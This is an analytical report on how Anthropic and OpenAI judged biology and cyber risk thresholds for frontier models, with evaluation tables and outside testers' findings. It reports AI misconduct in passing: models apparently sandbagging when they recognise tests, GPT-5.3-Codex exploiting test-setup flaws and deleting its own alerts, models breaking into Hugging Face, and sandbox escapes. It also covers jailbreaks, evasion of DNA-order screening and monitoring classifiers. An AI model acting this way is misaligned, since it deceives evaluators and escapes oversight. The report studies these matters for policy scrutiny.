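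The feasibility scores point the other way, because a team that works quickly towards a plan that would fail does not have a weapon. Anthropic described subtle but pervasive errors of judgement, in which Mythos 5.2 cited literature that was only superficially relevant and mistook small variations on existing work for new ideas. Anthropic concluded that the model was very good at reviewing literature and computational analysis but poor at judging what was new and which technical details mattered. A rare expert contributes that judgement, so on the narrower definition the evidence supports Anthropic's decision.

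The exercise has two weaknesses as a test of that definition. A phage expert team submitted the best report, which suggests that a team's own knowledge still mattered, but one report is weak evidence. A more direct test would compare teams that have the model but lack the key specialist with teams that have the specialist but no model. The teams also had serious operational problems, which Anthropic said might come from the products and tools around the model. The low feasibility scores may therefore partly reflect poor tools, and a determined group could fix some of those problems.

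### Whether CB-2 can give warning

Mowshowitz agreed that Mythos 5.2 did not cross CB-2, but he wanted to know what higher number would have changed Anthropic's mind. He expects a step change at some point, when someone finds a way around the models' characteristic failures, and he was "not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance". Anyone who saw the figure of 8.4 days in September could tell that the models were getting more useful, but not whether the threshold was at 15 days, at 50, or not on that scale at all.

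CB-2 has no numerical limit that outsiders can compare with their own estimates, but Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research does. One of that threshold's conditions is that AI doubles the company's rate of progress, and it applies if Anthropic either observes or expects this. A few days before the release of Mythos 5.2, METR estimated the acceleration inside Anthropic at 1.88 times, with a 95% interval from 1.62 to 2.28, for a newer internal model. Mowshowitz could compare this estimate with the limit and argue that Anthropic had no grounds for confidence that it was below it. The day after the release, Anthropic said in a filing for its planned share sale that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

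A numerical limit can mislead if it is badly chosen, like the 5× uplift limit in the Opus 4 trial, which nobody could have reached. A company can also stop just short of a published limit. But the lower limit in that trial was useful even though Opus 4 scored below it, because everyone could see that the score was close. For CB-2, Anthropic could publish a feasibility score or an amount of time saved at which it would treat a model as past the threshold, and revise it openly as it learned more.

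gentic.news locates the problem in the burden of proof. When a capability is hard to measure, the evidence for a crossing is always incomplete, so a developer that waits for evidence will tend to conclude "not crossed". It proposes intermediate warning levels, which would oblige a developer to act on partial evidence. Google DeepMind's alert thresholds follow the same idea. Anthropic has partly avoided the problem by applying safeguards for CB-2 early, but that tells the public nothing about how near the models are.

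Whether the August rewording hid an approach to the threshold or corrected a bad definition depends on which account of novel weapons is right. There is a good case that it was a correction. If the judgement of a few specialists is nearly all that a well-funded group lacks to make a new weapon, then a model that only speeds up reading and calculation adds little, and a threshold it could cross would not single out dangerous models. The Mythos 5.2 results fit this account, because time savings nearly doubled while no plan scored above 3 out of 10.

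The argument against the rewording is that experts are not the only constraint. A team with competent but not exceptional scientists might succeed by trying many more ideas, and a model that cuts three weeks of work to two days allows roughly seven attempts in the time of one. The narrower definition leaves out this route because it does not require the model to replace anyone. The timing also invites suspicion, since Anthropic published the new definition two months after saying that Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced actors. Under a test of significant help, that model might have crossed the threshold.

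Neither argument shows bad faith, and the early safeguards are evidence against it. But a developer that rewords a threshold as its models approach it can remove most of the doubt by judging the same models under both wordings and publishing both results. Otherwise, a reader who sees "below CB-2" in June and again in November can't be sure the two judgements mean the same thing.

### OpenAI's tests for Critical biology

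A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold if it can either help an expert create a novel threat or complete the whole engineering cycle unaided. OpenAI thinks several bottlenecks stand in the way, including coming up with creative ideas and designing novel pathogens, and its tests focus on design.

For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI replaced two of its three Critical-level tests with three new ones. These use unpublished laboratory data, so a model cannot have memorised the answers. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives an indicative threshold for each. In the table, the Astra column shows the better result where OpenAI tested both the ordinary model and a version that does not refuse.

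| Test | What the model must predict | Indicative threshold | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viral shells used in gene therapy | How well 1,100 variants package their DNA, after seeing 5,000 examples | 0.600 (rank correlation) | 0.528 |
| SHP2, a human protein | How single changes affect its function, with data on about half of 411 variants | 0.60 (share of variation explained) | 0.40 |
| Coronavirus cell entry | Which of 35 mammals' receptors let in each of three bat coronaviruses | 0.75 (combined score) | 0.45 |
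| Evolution of bacterial viruses | Which mutations will appear next in a 30-day experiment | 9.40 (lower is better) | 12.58 |

Astra was below the threshold on all four tests, and OpenAI concluded that it did not need Critical safeguards. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored 0.529, 0.30 and 0.43 on the first three, so only the SHP2 score had clearly changed. Two more gains of the same size would bring that score to the threshold, but two results are weak evidence of a trend.

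Astra came closest to the threshold on the viral-shell test, scoring about three-quarters of the way from the 0.288 of ESM-2, a freely available protein model, to the threshold. It was probably much further from the threshold on the evolution test. If that test's score is an average per mutation in natural logarithms, as is usual for this measure, Astra would have had to give the mutations that actually occur about 24 times as much probability as it did to reach the threshold.

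These numbers make OpenAI's judgement easier to follow than Anthropic's, but they are provisional. OpenAI wrote that setting thresholds for the three new tests was difficult. It relied on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and it expects to change both the methods and the thresholds. The tests are also less dangerous than the ability they stand in for. For example, the coronavirus experiment used existing spike proteins on particles that could not reproduce. A model that fails such constrained tasks may well fail at open-ended design too, which is how OpenAI interprets a low score on SHP2.

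Replacing tests can hide a model's approach to a threshold, as rewording the threshold can. Here it probably did not, because OpenAI published Astra's scores on the tests it was retiring, and they were far below the old limits. In one test, the model had to pick the one protein that binds from five similar candidates. Astra scored 0% against a limit of 30%. Random guessing would score about 20%, so the zero probably reflects how Astra answered more than what it knew. OpenAI had also noticed that some earlier versions of the model inferred the number of binders from a label that included "single_true". In the other test, Astra's DNA designs beat those of a free design program 11% of the time, against a limit of 90%. The scoring relied on another model's predictions, which a capable model might learn to imitate, including their mistakes.

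OpenAI's tests for the lower threshold, High, were nearing the end of their usefulness. Astra passed the indicative threshold on three out of four, and OpenAI was considering retiring two of them because models may have saturated them. OpenAI still described the High rating as a precaution that laboratory studies with novices might one day reverse. It had not confirmed the rating fourteen months after first applying it, to ChatGPT agent, and was already testing models for Critical.

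Refusals made the scores harder to interpret. On the 60-question test of tacit knowledge, Astra scored 63%, or 90% if every refusal counted as a correct answer, and the true figure lies somewhere between. Better safety training therefore makes a model's abilities more uncertain unless the developer also tests a version that does not refuse, as OpenAI did for most of its Critical tests.

SecureBio tested Astra before its release and found little change in knowledge but clearer gains in long tasks. A version that did not refuse requests reproduced published biological AI tools to 83% of their original performance, compared with 69% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On a test of evading the checks that DNA-synthesis companies run on orders, Astra gave the first answer SecureBio had seen that earned full marks for both its strategy and getting the fragments through, though SecureBio's experts doubted that it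 would be efficient or reliable in practice. In 2025, no Claude model had met both requirements of an earlier screening test.

### Conflicting findings on GPT-6.2

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026 and again gave a High rating in biology. It also rated the model Critical for cyber, as it had GPT-6 Astra. On OpenAI's own biological tests, Mowshowitz found slightly lower scores at the High level and small net progress at the Critical level. The outside evaluators came to different conclusions.

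| Evaluator | What they tested | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| SecureBio | Expert knowledge, reproduction of biological AI tools, evasion of DNA-order checks | Mixed changes, no distinct step up |
| Sequitur Research | Several weeks of simulated laboratory work without human steering | Large improvements |
| Two leading experts in pandemic science | Open-ended attempts to draw out ideas for new threats | Weak; little creativity or novelty |

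In SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test, three points above GPT-6 Astra. It improved slightly on human pathogens but did worse on molecular biology and on a test of highly specialised knowledge. A version without safeguards reached between 78% and 107% of published performance when reproducing biological AI tools. It scored 69.8% on evading DNA-order checks, against 72.8% for its predecessor.

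*Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of Sequitur's test, in which the model had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms in simulation and design a two-stage check of its results. The model planned the experiment, operated instruments, handled samples, recovered from mistakes and interpreted the data, with no guidance once the run had begun. Sequitur assumed an advanced, well-equipped laboratory. According to Mowshowitz, Sequitur found large improvements.

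The two pandemic experts used a version without safeguards and gave it short, open-ended prompts to imitate an adversary without specialist knowledge who is looking for dangerous ideas. They reported that the model "struggles to combine known biological concepts" into creative or novel scenarios. OpenAI withheld the details because publishing them might draw attention to harmful findings.

These results conflict less than they seem to, because each group tested a different ability. A model can get better at carrying out long procedures without knowing much more or having better ideas. Claude Opus 4 showed much the same pattern in 2025, improving on long tasks but hardly at all in knowledge.

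The two results bear on different conditions of the Critical threshold. The experts' verdict is only partial evidence on the first condition, helping an expert with a novel threat, because the adversary they imitated would ask worse questions than an expert would. Sequitur's result bears on the second condition, completing the engineering cycle without a human. A model with weak ideas could still meet that condition, since it includes threats that already exist. Sequitur's test had the largest reported gains of the outside tests, but it was the one for which OpenAI had no indicative threshold. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the tests used to assess Critical capabilities from "additional informational assessments", and Sequitur's falls in the second group.

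There are good reasons not to act on a simulated result alone. A simulated laboratory leaves out most of what caused the novices in Active Site's trial to fail, such as samples that go wrong without anyone noticing, and few laboratories have the equipment for a model to carry out the physical steps itself. But the second condition is about automation, and a simulation is the natural first test of that. With a provisional threshold, readers could have judged whether the improvement was a small step toward meeting the condition or most of the way there.

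The models may also have deliberately scored below their ability. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising that it was being tested, and Mowshowitz suspects that it underperformed in biology as a result. OpenAI had found that GPT-6 Astra, when told to score badly and evade detection, could do so in ways the company would probably not catch reliably.

SecureBio received the model on 26 October. Its most consequential finding was that the version with OpenAI's separate classifiers switched off refused only 2.1% of requests for help evading DNA-order checks, while comparable versions of earlier models had refused all of them. In some cases the model replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one and kept helping, which could still teach a user a method that works on the dangerous one. After SecureBio reported this on 30 October, OpenAI supplied an updated version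 that refused every request. The versions with full safeguards had refused all along, but jailbreaks can defeat classifiers, and OpenAI switches them off for some trusted users. SecureBio delivered its final report four days before the release.

### OpenAI's warning of a crossing

In the GPT-6.2 system card, OpenAI said it was "beginning to prepare for crossing our Critical threshold" in biology and was developing four representative scenarios to guide its threat models and safeguards. This warning was more specific than Anthropic's about CB-2 because OpenAI named the threshold and said that work had begun, but it did not give a date or say which model might cross it.

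The published scores do not explain the timing. GPT-6 Astra was below all four Critical-level thresholds, in two cases by a wide margin, and GPT-6.2 Astra made little further progress. OpenAI may have been reacting to Sequitur's results, or to research models it had not released. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, from the same month, reported that an internal research model matched or outperformed specialised models on many protein-design tasks. In laboratory tests, proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs showed signs of binding to five targets, although specialised models helped supply sequences and choose candidates. Designing a protein that binds is far easier than designing a pathogen that spreads. But protein design is part of the design bottleneck that OpenAI's threshold tests are meant to measure, and it was advancing in the laboratory while the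 scores on those tests barely moved.

Early notice matters more for Critical than it did for High, because a Critical rating halts development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. If the company starts designing them only after a test score passes the threshold, it has to stop work or break its own rule. It now has a set of tests it can repeat, and the *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), published on 30 October, reports results from the same four tests on a model for life-science research. If OpenAI keeps the tests and thresholds fixed for several releases, outsiders will be able to see whether its models are approaching Critical in biology. OpenAI would first have to set a threshold for automated laboratory work before they could do the same there.

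## OpenAI's High cyber rating for GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026

OpenAI's original framework barred the release of models rated above medium, so nothing it released in 2024 could have a High cyber rating at launch. When OpenAI revised the framework in April 2025, it said that even without safeguards its most advanced models could not yet pose severe cyber risks. On 5 February 2026, it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, and treated it as High for cyber. This was OpenAI's first High cyber rating, and the company had warned four times since November 2025 that one was coming.

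The early ratings relied on capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a deliberately flawed program or server to find a hidden piece of text. OpenAI used challenges at high-school, college and professional level. It added simulated networks with o3 in April 2025, at first in only two scenarios. GPT-5, released in August, scored 27% on capture-the-flag challenges and failed all four network scenarios on which OpenAI later rescored it. Scores that low support ruling out a High rating, because a model that cannot get through a practice network in 16 attempts is unlikely to automate attacks on a defended one.

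### Three tests for three skills

OpenAI studied past cyber incidents that had caused severe harm and found that each had required three skills. The attackers had to discover advanced exploits, carry an operation through from start to finish, and work consistently enough to spread the damage or stay hidden. From November 2025, OpenAI used one test for each skill:

- Capture-the-flag challenges test discovery and exploitation. OpenAI now used only the professional level, and counted a challenge as solved if at least one of 12 attempts succeeded.
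- CVE-Bench, a public set of known flaws in real web applications, tests consistency. The model gets a general goal, with no description of the flaw and no source code. OpenAI ran 34 of the 40 challenges and reported how often a single attempt worked, averaged over three runs.
- The Cyber Range, OpenAI's set of simulated networks, tests whole operations. The model has to plan an attack, find weaknesses and combine them to reach a goal. It passes a scenario if it succeeds at least once in 16 attempts.

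A model that solves a capture-the-flag challenge only 15% of the time will solve it at least once in 12 attempts about 86% of the time. One that completes a network scenario one time in ten will pass it about 81% of the time. These two tests therefore measure a model's best performance, which is relevant if an attacker is willing to keep trying. Only CVE-Bench measures reliability, and OpenAI's experts consider the vulnerabilities in it fairly straightforward.

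OpenAI set a threshold on each test, and a model that missed any of them was rated below High. Passing all three did not prove that a model was High, because capture-the-flag challenges follow scripted paths, CVE-Bench covers only web applications, and the simulated networks lacked the defences and clutter of a real, hardened network.

### Four warnings in eleven weeks

The first warning came in November 2025 with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It was the first model OpenAI had trained to use compaction, which lets a model continue a task after filling its context window (the amount of text it can handle at once). Compaction helps with hacking, which involves many dead ends and long computer logs. The model scored 76% on capture-the-flag and passed all four network scenarios that GPT-5 had failed. It still missed the thresholds on capture-the-flag and CVE-Bench. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group advised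 against a High rating but asked for harder tests and faster work on safeguards. In the system card, OpenAI said it expected models to cross the High threshold "in the near future".

OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (10 December 2025) pointed to the rise from 27% to 76% and said the company was planning as though each new model could reach High. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) noted that OpenAI gave no date and did not say which kinds of model it meant. Fouad Matin of OpenAI told Axios that the main cause was models' ability to work for long periods, and that a defended organisation would catch such brute-force attacks "pretty easily".

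Eight days later, OpenAI released GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) rated the model below High and repeated the November forecast. It had the best capture-the-flag score of any OpenAI model so far, but OpenAI said its occasional mistakes on CVE-Bench were incompatible with large-scale operations.

The fourth warning came on 23 January 2026, when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in a post that OpenAI would reach High for cyber "soon" and had been preparing for it. VOI's *OpenAI Prepares a Series of Codex Updates and Cyber Security Reinforcement* quotes the post. Altman also announced a month of Codex launches, starting the following week. The Decoder, in *OpenAI's upcoming Codex update will hit the company's "High" cybersecurity risk level*, took this to mean the coming updates would cross the High threshold.

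OpenAI's first warning came about eleven weeks before the rating, roughly half the notice it had given in biology. The December notice came 57 days before the rating, the GPT-5.2-Codex card 49 days before and Altman's post 13 days before.

### What changed with GPT-5.3-Codex

The table combines the scores OpenAI published for successive models. The 11 network scenarios come from the December card, and the 15 come from OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026).

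| Model | Capture-the-flag | CVE-Bench | Networks passed, of 11 | Networks passed, of 15 | Cyber rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 27% | Not given | Failed all 4 tried | Not tested | Below High |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | 76% | Slightly below GPT-5.2-Codex | 9 | 9 | Below High |
| GPT-5.2-Codex, December 2025 | Highest so far | 87% | 8 | 8 | Below High |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | Same as GPT-5.2-Codex | 90% | 10 | 12 | Treated as High |

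OpenAI kept adding scenarios, so the pass rates in different system cards are not comparable. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's pass rate fell from 82% in December to 60% in February because OpenAI had added four scenarios that it failed.

GPT-5.3-Codex did no better than GPT-5.2-Codex on capture-the-flag, and its CVE-Bench score rose from 87% to 90%. CVE-Bench had 34 challenges, each run three times, so the gain was about three more successes in 102 attempts, which could easily be chance. OpenAI had judged GPT-5.2-Codex too inconsistent to meet the CVE-Bench threshold, but judged that GPT-5.3-Codex met it. Unless OpenAI moved the threshold, it lies somewhere between 87% and 90%.

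GPT-5.3-Codex improved more clearly on the simulated networks. It passed two of the four new scenarios, while both earlier Codex models had failed all four. In one, it had to notice that a server was running a modified program, find a copy, work out how it worked and use a flaw in it to take over the server. Earlier models had managed this only when OpenAI told them the exact memory addresses to use. GPT-5.3-Codex was also the first to reliably control a machine through an unstable connection. In two other scenarios it found mistakes in OpenAI's test setup and exploited them, once to delete the alerts it had triggered. OpenAI fixed the mistakes, and the model then solved one of the two scenarios as intended. It still failed the other, which involved evading detection, and two more scenarios.

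Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, found much less change. Its February results, with all three models on the same challenges, were:

| Type of challenge | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on simulated networks | 100% | 68% | 86% |
| Finding and exploiting flaws | 80% | 75% | 72% |
| Evading detection | 53% | 52% | 53% |

Irregular ran the older models with different software, so small differences mean little, but there is no sign of a step up from GPT-5.2. Neither Codex model solved any challenge on CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of multi-stage attacks under realistic constraints. In November, Irregular had also rated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max about equal to GPT-5 or slightly weaker. It could not make full use of compaction then, which may explain why it missed the improvement OpenAI saw.

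The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, was more impressed. Its experts used GPT-5.3-Codex to find previously unknown bugs in real software, and the model was still making progress on difficult tasks after tens of hours. These findings are directly relevant to the part of the threshold about discovering useful vulnerabilities. The outside evidence was weaker for the other part, automating whole attacks. According to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026), no model completed the UK AI Security Institute's 32-step simulated corporate attack until Anthropic's Mythos did in spring 2026.

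A model needed to pass all three tests to be High, so OpenAI had been able to rule out High whenever a model failed one. GPT-5.3-Codex failed none of them. OpenAI could no longer rule out High on those grounds, but it also had no proof that the model was High, so it called the rating precautionary. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI lacked "definitive evidence" that the model could fully automate cyberattacks. Altman was less careful on launch day, calling GPT-5.3-Codex the first OpenAI model that "hits 'high' for cybersecurity".

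### Safeguards and access

OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex to help with ordinary security work, to give limited help with riskier requests and to refuse to damage other people's systems. It also adapted ChatGPT agent's two-layer monitoring, in which a second model backs up a fast classifier. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, the second model caught 78% of dangerous requests and 89% of dangerous answers, but only about a quarter of the answers it flagged were dangerous.

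OpenAI's user guide *Cyber Safety* says that the system sends high-risk requests to GPT-5.2 because that model is less capable at hacking. Results from OpenAI's network scenarios support that description, since GPT-5.2 Thinking passed only 7 of the 11 older ones, but Irregular's results do not.

Anyone who logged in could use the model's cyber abilities by default. People who often made risky requests had to verify their identity through a new programme called Trusted Access for Cyber. The programme was intended for penetration testers (who attack systems with the owner's permission) and other defenders. OpenAI could also restrict or ban accounts. It had not yet offered the model to outside developers through its programming interface.

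These defences had known weaknesses at launch. Red-teamers spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks and found six complete and 14 partial ones. In another 2,151 hours, they found 132 dangerous exchanges that the second model had failed to block. The UK AI Security Institute took about ten hours to write a single message that got forbidden answers to 78% of a test set, with up to 200 tries per request. OpenAI decided not to delay the release over the red-teamers' jailbreaks and to fix them later. With ChatGPT agent, it had patched the universal jailbreaks the institute found.

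OpenAI relied more on catching misuse after the fact than it had for biology. This approach is easier to justify for hacking because defenders and attackers ask for much the same help, so strict blocking would also hurt defenders. In March, OpenAI extended the High cyber safeguards to GPT-5.4 Thinking, its first general-purpose model to have them.

### The dispute over internal safeguards

The main criticism at launch concerned OpenAI's internal use of the model. According to The Decoder's copy of the framework, large-scale internal deployment of a model rated High for cyber requires safeguards against misalignment, which are measures to stop the model from deceiving its developers or sabotaging their work. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported that the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of releasing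 the model without these safeguards. Since January, California's SB 53 had required large AI companies to follow their own published safety frameworks, with possible fines in the millions of dollars.

OpenAI replied that its wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require these safeguards only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said it had found no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had this ability. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project added that OpenAI could not prove that the model lacked autonomy, since a less advanced predecessor had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks independently. The state attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

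The text supports the critics' reading. It mentions long-range autonomy when explaining the danger, but does not limit the requirement to models that have it. OpenAI's reading does fit the rule's purpose, because a model that cannot act alone for long is unlikely to carry out a plan against its developer.

The larger weakness in OpenAI's defence is its inconsistent standard of proof. It treated the model as High for cyber because it could not rule that out, but accepted an absence of evidence as reason not to do the same for autonomy, while admitting that it had no robust tests for autonomy and relied on proxies. In the same system card, it credited the model with "improved long-horizon autonomy", and CAISI had watched the model work for tens of hours. OpenAI had monitored its staff's use of Codex for five months, but conceded that this could not prevent harm and would not meet the standard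 for a formal safeguards report.

The argument returned in July 2026, after OpenAI models broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. Nolan reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...* that the models had apparently operated on their own for days. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, asked where the safeguards were now that OpenAI's own condition for them seemed to be met. The incident shows how little time OpenAI had to build safeguards it had said were not yet necessary, although it involved newer models and so is not evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy.

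### How far the crossing was foreseen

The February rating was expected. OpenAI had named the threshold in each of its four warnings, and capture-the-flag scores had risen steeply beforehand. But as in biology, OpenAI was partly forecasting its own decision, and according to IT Brief UK it had also trained GPT-5.3-Codex to identify software vulnerabilities. OpenAI was probably already testing the model by 23 January, so Altman's post was closer to an announcement than a prediction.

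The jump in the published scores came before the High rating, between August and November 2025, when the capture-the-flag score nearly tripled and OpenAI's models went from failing every network scenario to passing most of them. Part of that gain probably came from compaction, which let the model keep working where an earlier one would have run out of context. A reader of GPT-5's scores in August would have had little reason to expect a High rating within six months. OpenAI first explicitly warned of the rating when it published the November scores, eleven weeks ahead of the rating but after the jump had already happened.

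## Claude Mythos Preview and its cyber results, April 2026

On 7 April 2026, two months after OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High for cyber, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. With little human help, the model could find unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and write working attacks that exploited them. Instead of releasing it generally, Anthropic gave access only to selected organisations for defensive work. Anthropic had no cyber threshold, so it did not make a designation like the one it had made for Claude Opus 4 in biology.

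### A decision outside the policy

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), which took effect five days before the announcement, has four thresholds, none of which concerns cyber attacks. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns sabotage by AI systems, and one concerns the automation of research. In the system card, Anthropic wrote that its decision not to make the model generally available "does not stem from" the policy's requirements.

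In its May 2025 policy, Anthropic listed cyber operations as an ability that might need stronger safeguards, but said it did not yet know where to set a threshold or what safeguards to require. It said a threshold might prove unnecessary because the same abilities help defenders. It planned to decide in a later version and, in the meantime, to consider tiered access or phased release for models with advanced cyber skills. Anthropic added no cyber threshold when it rewrote the policy in February 2026, but in April it restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview much as it had suggested in the 2025 policy.

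One possible reason for the omission is that the policy covers the most severe harms, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, and many serious cyber attacks would fall short of that. Anthropic also reserved the right to pause development or deployment when its commitments did not require it, so the restriction was voluntary but consistent with the policy.

The policy therefore set no level of cyber ability at which Anthropic had to restrict a model or could lift the restriction. Nine weeks later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public with safeguards against hacking. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) contrasted this with Anthropic's earlier position that no existing safeguards were sufficient. Anthropic had said in April roughly what a general release would involve, but outsiders had no written standard for checking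 whether the new safeguards were good enough.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic called the restricted programme Project Glasswing. Its partners maintain important software infrastructure, and the terms limited them to cybersecurity work. Anthropic charged them $25 per million input tokens (fragments of text) and $125 per million output tokens. According to Quartz (2026), the company committed up to $100 million in usage credits.

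Glasswing was meant to give defenders a head start. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that over 99% of the flaws Anthropic had found were still unpatched. They expect AI to favour defenders eventually, as earlier automated bug-finding tools did, because developers will fix flaws before they publish their code. Until then, attackers could gain more if a company releases such a model carelessly.

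Anthropic monitored partners' use of the model with probe classifiers, which check a model's internal activity for signs of misuse. The probes looked for three kinds of request: clearly prohibited ones such as building computer worms, high-risk ones such as writing exploits, and common ones such as looking for software flaws. Anthropic blocked none of these, so that partners could use the model freely for defence. In future models for the general public, it planned to block the prohibited requests and, in many or most cases, the high-risk ones.

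In February, OpenAI had given logged-in users access to GPT-5.3-Codex's cyber abilities by default. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic instead relied on choosing users in advance, which protects better against strangers but also shuts out most defenders.

### How far Mythos Preview was ahead of Opus 4.6

Anthropic compared the model with Claude Opus 4.6, its strongest earlier model. The table combines results from the system card, the post by Carlini and colleagues, and two pages (*Section 3* and *Firefox 147*) of an outside summary that gives the figures in the card's charts.

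| Test | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench: 35 capture-the-flag challenges | 100% | 100% |
| CyberGym: reproducing 1,507 known flaws in open-source software | 67% | 83% |
| Firefox 147: partial or full control | 15.2% | 84% |
| Firefox 147 without the two most exploitable bugs: partial or full control | 7.6% | 85.2% |
| The same, full control only | About 0% | 4.4% |
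| OSS-Fuzz: full control of a program, in about 7,000 runs | 0 | 10 |

Cybench does not measure the gap between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview because Opus 4.6 had already solved every task in it. Anthropic was considering whether to stop reporting tests of this kind. CyberGym tests whether a model can reproduce a flaw in real software from a general description. The score rose by 16 points, a substantial but not extraordinary improvement.

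The differences are much larger when the model has to turn a flaw into an attack. In the Firefox test, Anthropic started from 50 kinds of crash that Opus 4.6 had found in version 147 of the browser and that its maker, Mozilla, had since fixed. The model had to choose a promising crash and use it to take control of a program. It had five attempts from each kind of crash, or 250 in all. The test left out some of the browser's defences, including its sandbox, which isolates web content from the rest of the computer.

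Carlini and colleagues report 181 full exploits by Mythos Preview and 29 cases of partial control, which together make up the 84% in the table. In an earlier version of the experiment, Opus 4.6 had produced only two full exploits in several hundred attempts. But almost every success by Mythos Preview relied on the same two bugs. When Anthropic removed them, the model still gained at least partial control about as often, but its full exploits fell to about 11. That was still an improvement on Opus 4.6, which achieved almost no full exploits with or without the two bugs. However, the figure of 181 alone would lead a reader to overestimate how reliably Mythos Preview could exploit an arbitrary flaw.

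In the OSS-Fuzz test, Anthropic ran the models on about a thousand open-source projects and graded the worst crash they caused on a five-step scale. Opus 4.6 caused roughly 250 to 275 crashes at the two mildest levels and one at the third. Mythos Preview caused 595 at those two levels. It also took full control of ten fully patched programs, which Opus 4.6 had never done.

**Results on real software.** Anthropic also had the model look for zero-day flaws, which it could not have memorised from its training data. Carlini and colleagues say that it found and exploited such flaws in every major operating system and web browser when told to. The oldest bug was 27 years old. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked for an attack in the evening and had a complete one by morning. This result comes closest to measuring uplift for non-experts, but Anthropic's engineers are not typical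 non-experts, and the paper does not report how often such requests failed.

Outsiders could check little of this in April, because Anthropic could not describe unpatched flaws without helping attackers. Instead, it published cryptographic fingerprints of its findings so that it could later prove it had them. Security contractors reviewed 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating on 89% of them.

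The model also failed at some hard tasks. It could not write a working exploit for a flaw in a virtual machine monitor, the software that keeps cloud customers apart. An outside tester found that the model could escape badly configured sandboxes but did not discover a new way out of a properly configured, fully patched one.

Under OpenAI's framework, a company would have had to decide whether these results met the Critical threshold for unaided zero-day attacks on hardened systems. The operating system and browser results support a Critical rating, and the two failures count against it. Ruling it out would have been difficult. Anthropic did not have to publish a judgement on such a question, but it acted more cautiously than OpenAI's rules require for a model rated High.

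### What Anthropic had written a month earlier

In March, Anthropic had described Opus 4.6 as "currently far better at identifying and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them". Carlini and colleagues quoted this in April to show how quickly this had changed. In their tests, Opus 4.6 had a near-zero success rate at developing exploits unaided.

The March statement was accurate about Opus 4.6, and the word "currently" left room for change, but it gave little indication of how soon that change would come. Anthropic already had a much stronger model, and had made an early version of Mythos Preview available to its staff on 24 February, six weeks before the announcement. Training had suggested such strong general abilities that, for the first time, the company held a model back from wide internal use for a 24-hour review of whether it might damage Anthropic's own systems. Carlini and colleagues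 wrote that they had tested Mythos Preview's hacking skills over the past month, so they may not have known the extent of those skills when Anthropic published the March statement.

Opus 4.6's cyber scores were an ambiguous guide to what Mythos Preview would be able to do. Opus 4.6 had saturated Cybench but scored near zero on exploit development, the skill that mattered most. Anthropic had not explicitly trained Mythos Preview to hack. Carlini and colleagues attribute its skills to general improvements in programming, reasoning and autonomy. If they are right, anyone trying to predict the result should have watched those abilities as well as the cyber scores.

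### The UK AI Security Institute's simulated attacks

The strongest independent evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which has tested models' hacking skills since 2023. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025.

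Mythos Preview stood out when it had to carry out a long series of actions, but not on easier isolated challenges. UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It’s Hyped Up to Be?* reported that it completed more than 85% of AISI's "apprentice" tasks, but that GPT-5.4, Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's Codex 5.3 were in a similar range across several levels of difficulty.

AISI measures this with cyber ranges, which are simulated networks. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company, from exploring its network to taking it over. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. The model can use up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

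| Model | Average steps completed | Attempts that finished |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 of 32 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | 22 of 32 | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version, May | Not given | 6 of 10 |

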